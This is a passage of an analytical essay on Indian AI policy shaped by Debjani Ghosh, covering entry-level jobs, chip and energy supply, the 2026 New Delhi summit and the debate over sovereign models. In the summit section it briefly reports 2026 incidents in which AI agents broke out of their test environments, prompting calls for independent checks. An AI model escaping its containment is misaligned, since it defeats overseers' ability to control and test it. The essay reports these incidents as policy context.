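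She expects such jobs to pay more because judgement is worth more than routine labour. This matters to her because she cares more about income per person, which she wants to reach 15,000–18,000 dollars, than about total GDP. Specialised jobs for a few would not raise the typical Indian's income much, so her hopes depend on the sandwich model spreading widely.

NITI Aayog's website lists an article titled "AI won't kill work but entry-level jobs may get scarce". The list doesn't name the author, but the title is close to the position Ghosh had reached by then. Another title, "Don't Write IT's Obit Just Yet", echoes a post she wrote in February, which The Tribune reproduced in *AI a structural rewrite, not a disruption*. She wrote that the technology services industry seems finished every few years, and that "each time, the obituary was written early".

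That argument relies on history, as does the jobs roadmap, which cites printing presses and office computers as technologies that eventually created more work than they destroyed. But when an officer in Mussoorie brought up India's past failures with new technology, Ghosh answered that "we can't learn much from history in today's world". If she is right, the industry's earlier recoveries are also weak evidence that it will recover again. She had just explained that this time might be different because the new jobs do not number in the millions.

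### What Indian hiring shows so far

The largest Indian IT firms now employ 5–6% fewer people than in 2023, according to a digest of Financial Times reporting on the Chinese site Huxiu. They would have grown by about 10% in three years if they had followed the roadmap's good scenario and shrunk by about 9% if they had followed the bad one, so they are closer to the bad one so far. But they employ only part of the tech workforce, and multinationals' own centres in India may have hired some of the people they shed. Tech job openings fell to a 28-month low in June 2026, 17% below a year earlier.

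The best evidence for Ghosh's view comes from *India's Jobs in Transition* (Ahmed, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a study by economists at Ashoka University. It used seven waves of the government's labour force survey and matched occupations to measures of how much AI could affect them. India added 2.4 million salaried and casual jobs for software, database and network professionals between 2018 and 2025, and even the occupations most exposed to AI kept growing. The roadmap's good scenario would need slightly fewer new tech jobs a year than India averaged over that period, so it is not unusually high by past standards. But the data stop in 2025, and the economists warn that AI adoption is still early and that these trends could change within a few years.

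They are more worried about the middle of the labour market. Jobs grew fastest in low-skill work, such as construction labour and cleaning, and more modestly in some professions, with little growth in between. Median real wages rose by 22.6% for professionals but fell by about 20% for technicians and associate professionals, the level just below. A tester who loses her job can't easily become a software architect, and the mid-level jobs she might once have moved into are not growing much.

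According to the study, about 300 million people do non-farm work, so the 10 million or so in technology and customer service are little more than 3% of them. NITI Aayog's jobs roadmap gives the tech sector's share of the total workforce as 13%, which can't be right. If everything went well, technology and customer service would add 325,000–450,000 jobs a year between 2023 and 2031, while 8–10 million Indians enter the workforce each year, according to Pokharna (2026) in *AI and the vanishing first job*.

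Pokharna argues that layoffs are the wrong measure of AI's effect on IT jobs, because firms can hire fewer beginners without dismissing anyone. IT firms used to hire graduates who were not yet very productive, train them and promote them. A developer with an AI assistant now gets more work done, so firms need fewer beginners. Unemployment among Indian graduates is 11.2%, against 3.1% overall. The government's *Economic Survey 2024-25* described the effect on entry-level jobs as a concern for policymakers before the Hub published any of these plans.

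Two researchers at O P Jindal Global University made the sharpest objection to the growth model, though they did not name it. In the Deccan Herald in February 2026, they argued that people displaced from routine office work usually move sideways or down, into crowded occupations with stagnant pay. The growth report assumes that these people stay in their sector and remain about as productive, so its figure of 500–600 billion dollars is too high if the researchers are right. They would rather use AI to support people whose work is hard to automate, such as rural health workers, because it could raise their output without replacing them. Ghosh shares some of this thinking. She told Singh that AI should start from a farmer's or a hospital's problem, not from the technology.

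The fall in entry-level hiring is also a problem for the human sandwich. Someone has to check the machine's work, and people learn to do that by doing the work themselves first. A white paper from the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras makes this point about password resets, basic contract reviews and routine code, according to Deshmukh (2026), who translated The Hindu's report on it into Japanese. The paper leaves open whether firms will redesign junior jobs around supervising AI and correcting its errors or simply hire fewer juniors. In September India's chief economic adviser, V. Anantha Nageswaran, also warned that on-the-job apprenticeships were shrinking, and Free Press Journal's *'Bottom Rungs Being Sawn Off'* reports that he wants management schools to teach judgement instead.

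Each firm has a reason to leave training to others, because rivals can hire away the people it trains. A talent mission could pay firms to take on beginners, but the jobs roadmap doesn't propose this. The roadmap also includes no support for people between jobs, although NITI Aayog's growth report had suggested testing insurance against lost wages. Kapoor and Saad (2025) argued in the Economic Times that displaced workers need guidance and a realistic route to a new job as well as money, and that AI could destroy far more jobs than it creates. If that happens, many people would retrain for jobs that don't exist.

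## Frontier models, sovereignty and India's international role, 2025–2026

Ghosh's plans for growth and jobs assume that Indian firms can keep buying the chips, electricity and AI models they need. She was already worried about that supply in early 2025. In *The State Of AI*, a NITI Aayog discussion paper from that February, she described how the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a strong model despite American limits on chip exports. She thought the limits might even have sped up China's move towards self-reliance.

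DeepSeek said it had trained its V3 model for $5.6 million, using about 2,000 Nvidia chips for two months. That figure is roughly the cost of renting the chips for one training run, at about two dollars per chip per hour, and excludes staff and earlier experiments. Ghosh qualified her comments with "if these claims hold true", but she took the episode as evidence that ingenuity could beat money. She concluded that India should research more efficient models, bring Indian AI researchers home from abroad and advocate "sovereign and ethical AI".

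That April, she set out three priorities for India at the Carnegie Global Tech Summit, according to The Tribune's *Debjani Ghosh delves upon India's AI potential at Carnegie Global Tech Summit*. She wanted India to choose key supply chains and intensify research for them, to turn renewable energy into a strategic advantage, and to lead on a framework centred on the wellbeing of people and the planet. She admitted that China was ahead on clean energy.

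### Research, chips and energy

Ghosh made the case for research at greater length in *Beyond Planning*, written with Sharad Sharma, who founded iSPIRT, a think tank for India's software product industry. China spent 2.68% of its GDP on research and development in 2024, or about 496 billion dollars, while India has usually spent around 0.7%. *Beyond Planning* puts India's total at less than 100 billion dollars, which is much too generous, because 0.7% of an economy of about four trillion dollars is under 30 billion.

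Ghosh and Sharma thought China had succeeded through focus as well as money. Under its Made in China 2025 plan, China concentrated on ten industries, set up 40 research centres and national laboratories, and got universities, state-owned firms and private companies to work together. India spreads less money over more fields. They recommended a task force that would publish regular progress reports and hold people to the plan.

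The comparison is too favorable to China. The reference list includes a Carnegie Mellon article whose title suggests that Made in China 2025 missed its goals, but Ghosh and Sharma never discuss it. They also count the first transplant of a gene-edited pig's heart into a person among China's breakthroughs of 2024, though surgeons in Maryland did it in 2022. But the spending gap is real, and better planning alone won't close it.

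In her April 2026 talk in Mussoorie, Ghosh described the chip supply chain to the civil servants, according to Anand S. American companies dominate chip design software, and one Dutch company, ASML, dominates the machines that print circuits onto chips. Japan and South Korea supply materials, China controls the critical minerals, and Taiwan has the foundries that make the chips. India has minerals and engineers who design chips, but it can't process the minerals or make the chips. Ghosh said that "sovereignty has to come with trusted alliances" and didn't claim that India could replace all these suppliers.

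Ghosh had shifted her support from renewables to nuclear power, because reactors produce power 93% of the time, against 35–40% for solar and wind. She acknowledged that India's need for uranium could create another dependence. India's data centres may grow from 1.5 gigawatts of capacity in 2025 to 9 gigawatts by 2030, according to Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from Carnegie India. Few reactors ordered now would be running by then. Most existing data centres are in cities that are short of water, and developers can build new ones without a full environmental impact assessment.

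Ghosh thought India's best opportunity was in edge computing, running AI on a device instead of in a distant data centre. "In the near future, you will have intelligence loaded on this watch," she told the officials. The field is young and India has the design skills. She also thought no country yet dominated newer kinds of hardware, such as quantum computers and neuromorphic chips, whose design imitates the brain.

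Edge computing would reduce one kind of dependence, since a model stored on a watch keeps working if a foreign company closes its servers. It would also need less data-centre power. But the watch still needs a chip, and India would face the same shortage of foundries. India would also still need access to a large model, because small models often get their abilities from large ones through distillation, a technique Ghosh had described in her DeepSeek paper.

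### The India AI Impact Summit

India hosted the fourth in a series of global AI summits in New Delhi in February 2026. It was the first held in the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America), and about 600,000 people attended. Ghosh co-chaired the working group on AI for economic growth and social good with the Netherlands and Indonesia.

In her July podcast with Singh, Ghosh said the group's members had agreed on the approach but had meant different things by "impact". Without a shared definition, she said, someone would claim, "I did a pilot, and that is impact." The group began to define impact by what changes for people, such as better livelihoods or longer, healthier lives.

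Its main product was the Global AI Impact Commons, a shared collection of AI projects that countries can copy. It opened with more than 80 stories from over 30 countries. Ghosh said the group had to be very selective because many submissions described an innovation without showing that it had helped anyone. Singh and colleagues say every entry follows the same format, which covers the results, the partners, and the money, staff and technology another country would need. One entry describes Adalat AI, a system used in Indian courtrooms. It needs few resources and suits countries that share India's common-law tradition, and African countries are now piloting it.

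The Commons leaves out failures. If five countries tried the same crop-advice tool and it helped farmers in only one, a sixth country would read about the success but not the four failures. Singh and colleagues recommend adding failed projects, and warn that the collection will become unreliable without permanent funding and staff to check it. Carnegie India advised the working group and contributed to the Commons, so these critics want it to succeed.

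Ghosh would judge the Commons by how many countries adopt its stories and how many contribute their own. Those numbers are easy to collect, but they don't measure impact as she defines it, because a country could adopt a story and run a pilot without improving anyone's life.

Her advice on reaching large populations draws on India's digital public infrastructure. She told Singh that the builders of Aadhaar and UPI had started from a problem people cared about and kept the shared system minimal. She praised Aadhaar for using the ordinary QR code, which anyone with a phone can scan. She argued that AI should likewise fit into a farmer's existing routine, and that the best AI is "invisible".

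Invisibility suits a payment system much better than it suits welfare decisions, because people notice at once when a payment fails. The widow in Hyderabad who lost her rice could not have challenged the mistake without knowing that a computer had made it. Ghosh did say that invisible AI had to be safe and that people needed reasons to trust it. For decisions like that one, they would also need to be told that AI was involved.

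She wants other developing countries to learn from India's experience, and in 2025 she wrote that India could help shape "the future of AI for the developing world". In July she praised African projects and criticised a "Western narrative" that values complex products over simple ones. She also said that rich and poor countries were all "at the starting line" in spreading AI's benefits across whole populations. That may be true of using AI, but she also expects most of the economic value to go to the United States and China, so a poor country could use AI well and still send much of the gain abroad.

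### The summit and safety

The first of these summits, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, was about the dangers of the most advanced AI. Critics said that India had dropped the subject. The count by Singh and colleagues supports this criticism, at least for the declarations.

| Summit | Mentions of "AI safety" in the declaration | Countries endorsing it | Did the US endorse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
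| Bletchley, 2023 | 15 | 28 | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | 14 | 10 | Yes |
| Paris, 2025 | 6 | 58 | No |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 0 | 92 | Yes |

The New Delhi declaration refers to "secure and trusted" AI instead. Companies' promises changed as well. In Seoul, sixteen companies made voluntary commitments on the safety of frontier models, the most capable models of their time. In New Delhi, thirteen promised to publish data on how people use their systems and to test those systems in more languages and cultures. These promises are useful, especially for Indian users, but they don't address the dangers discussed at the Bletchley summit.

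Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras, co-chaired the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI. He answered the critics in another episode of the podcast on which Singh and Ghosh appeared. According to the episode's description, the conversation "sets the record straight" about the idea that India had set frontier risks aside. The best evidence for his side is his group's proposal for an AI Safety Commons, a shared repository that would help developing countries test and evaluate AI systems, which few of them could afford to do alone.

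Still, a working group's proposal carries less weight than a declaration that 92 countries endorsed. By September, Ravindran had gone further. In *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, Ravindran and Joshi (2026) responded to incidents that summer in which AI agents had broken out of their test environments, and called for independent checks on AI systems and tiered rules on access in India. According to CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026), many analysts thought that wider adoption and its consequences were a more immediate concern for India than a global slowdown in AI development. India will need independent checks even if it never builds a frontier model, because its banks and ministries will be using other countries' agents.

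### Did Ghosh change her mind about sovereign models?

Sovereign AI means that a country can run the AI it depends on without another state or company being able to cut off its access. People disagree about whether this requires a model built domestically, and Ghosh gave two quite different answers in 2026.

In Mussoorie on 8 April she asked, "Why do we want a sovereign model?" According to Anand S, she said that sovereignty should be "at the data layer" and that the choice of model didn't matter. Later that month, she and Nageswaran, the chief economic adviser, wrote a column on diffusion, the spread of AI into everyday use. The Goan's *India's AI pivot* (2026) summarises their argument that leadership would depend increasingly on "diffusion at scale". They warned that separate datasets and fragmented governance could hold India back.

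In the podcast published on 2 July, Singh suggested that India's advantage lay in deploying AI widely as well as in frontier research. Ghosh rejected this framing. She said India had to do both, because without frontier research it would be "diffusing imported intelligence", with foreign companies turning Indian data into intelligence and selling it back. She was "dead against" diffusion without the means to control what flowed through it, and asked what would happen to hospitals, schools and government offices if the supply of imported intelligence stopped.

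She said an article of hers on the subject had come out that morning. This may be "India shouldn't shy away from frontier AI", which NITI Aayog lists on its website without an author. The title alone doesn't establish authorship, because Ghosh shares the byline on several of the listed articles. The web addresses of two listed India Today pieces name her and B.V.R. Subrahmanyam, who has served as NITI Aayog's chief executive.

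India's dependence on American models became a more urgent subject over the same months. On 7 April, the day before the Mussoorie talk, the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at computer security. Anthropic said the model had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser (Chaudhuri 2026, *Securing Access to Frontier AI*). On 23 April India's finance minister met the heads of major banks to assess their exposure, according to the blog Drishtikone.

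Then in June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. In *The fable lesson*, Yadav (2026) wrote that India had until then treated AI models like electricity, plugging in without worrying much about who had built them. He cited a report that 41% of Indian workers use AI almost every day, compared with 26% in China and 19% in the United States.

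Ghosh didn't say that the June order changed her mind. She named neither model in the interview and spoke of a cut-off as a future possibility: "I hope it never happens, but what if it does?" That wording would be odd after the order, so she may have recorded the interview earlier.

Ghosh did reverse her position on models specifically. In April she treated control of the data as enough, but by July she thought it wasn't, because a foreign company would still control the step from data to intelligence. The change may be less significant than it appears. The April quotation comes from an attendee's account, and the "it" in the quotation seems to refer to an application, so she may have been talking about how to build particular products. She had also called for research on models in February 2025, so by July she had moved back towards her earlier view.

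Ghosh worried about foreign suppliers throughout. In the same talk in which she questioned sovereign models, she listed the weak points in the chip supply chain and said that success required strength in energy, computing, models and applications together.

She didn't define the "machinery" she wanted in July. If she meant a model that competes with the best American ones, building it would be very expensive. But India could download an open model, such as one of DeepSeek's, adapt it with Indian data and run it on computers in India. Nobody abroad could switch that copy off. India would still depend on others for the next version and might have to wait for the newest abilities.

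### The case for building and the case for diffusion first

The case for a home-built model is strongest where a cut-off would do damage quickly. A country can stockpile uranium, and if it loses its chip supplier it can keep using the chips it has, but if it rents a model over the internet, it can lose access the same day. Kapoor and Zutshi note that the United States already uses export controls on encryption code, chips and chip-making equipment, and they expect frontier models to be next. According to Business Today's *Why India's dependence on foreign AI is raising sovereignty concerns* (2026), Vivek Raghavan of Sarvam AI, an Indian model developer, has warned of "technological colonisation".

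Computer security adds to the case. After the Mythos announcement, *The Mythos Factor* (Arun, 2026) argued that India had to build its own frontier AI. A bank can use last year's model to answer customers, but if attackers have a better model than its security staff do, they will find flaws that the staff miss. An Indian model that was a year behind would only partly solve this, but it would still be much better than nothing during a cut-off.

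Those who would put diffusion first reply that India can't catch up soon and would neglect more useful work by trying. Yadav notes that India lacks the computing power and has no domestic chip industry to supply it. According to Webindia123's *World Bank says India should scale small AI applications* (2026), World Bank economist Vincent Belinga recommended spreading existing applications and investing selectively at the frontier. In *An intelligent way to ensure AI sovereignty*, Aneja (2026) wants India to measure whether AI helps people and to manage its dependence on others. In *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, Joshi (2026) considers complete sovereignty unrealistic for most countries, but doesn't think they must depend on the United States or China.

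Yadav would protect India's access through the size of its market, which no global AI company can ignore. This would work better against a company than against a government. Anthropic presumably wanted to keep its Indian customers in June, but the order applied to them anyway. An agreement between governments, such as the India–US "trusted corridor" that Chaudhuri proposes, would include the government that issues such orders, although a later administration could abandon it.

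The budgets favour diffusion for now. The Indian government approved more than ₹10,300 crore for the five-year IndiaAI Mission, which funds computing power, models and skills. According to Tech Policy Press, it released ₹21.79 crore in 2024–25 and ₹379.15 crore in 2025–26, and had released nothing for 2026–27 when it reported to parliament. These releases total just under 4% of the budget, or roughly 49 million dollars. A bigger budget would not have helped much while the government was releasing money this slowly.

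Private money is far more plentiful. Around the summit, Reliance pledged 110 billion dollars over seven years and Adani 100 billion by 2035, mostly for data centres and related infrastructure. India also set a target of 100,000 GPUs, the chips that run AI, by the end of 2026. The data centres and chips would give Indian developers somewhere to train models. But a data centre in India doesn't protect anyone from a cut-off if it runs an American company's model, because the June order applied to foreign users wherever they were.

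On 2 December 2026, IANS's *Experts examine how AI sovereignty should be defined and measured in India* (2026) reported that specialists in New Delhi were working on a practical classification to guide policy, procurement and investment. The classification could help with a choice Ghosh left open in July, when Singh asked where she would put the next wave of AI investment and she answered, "Across the stack." In Mussoorie she had advised officials with limited budgets to "pick five things, but go all in", and she and Sharma had praised China for concentrating its money. India could follow both pieces of advice by funding a few projects at every layer, from chips to applications, but it would have to leave out many others.
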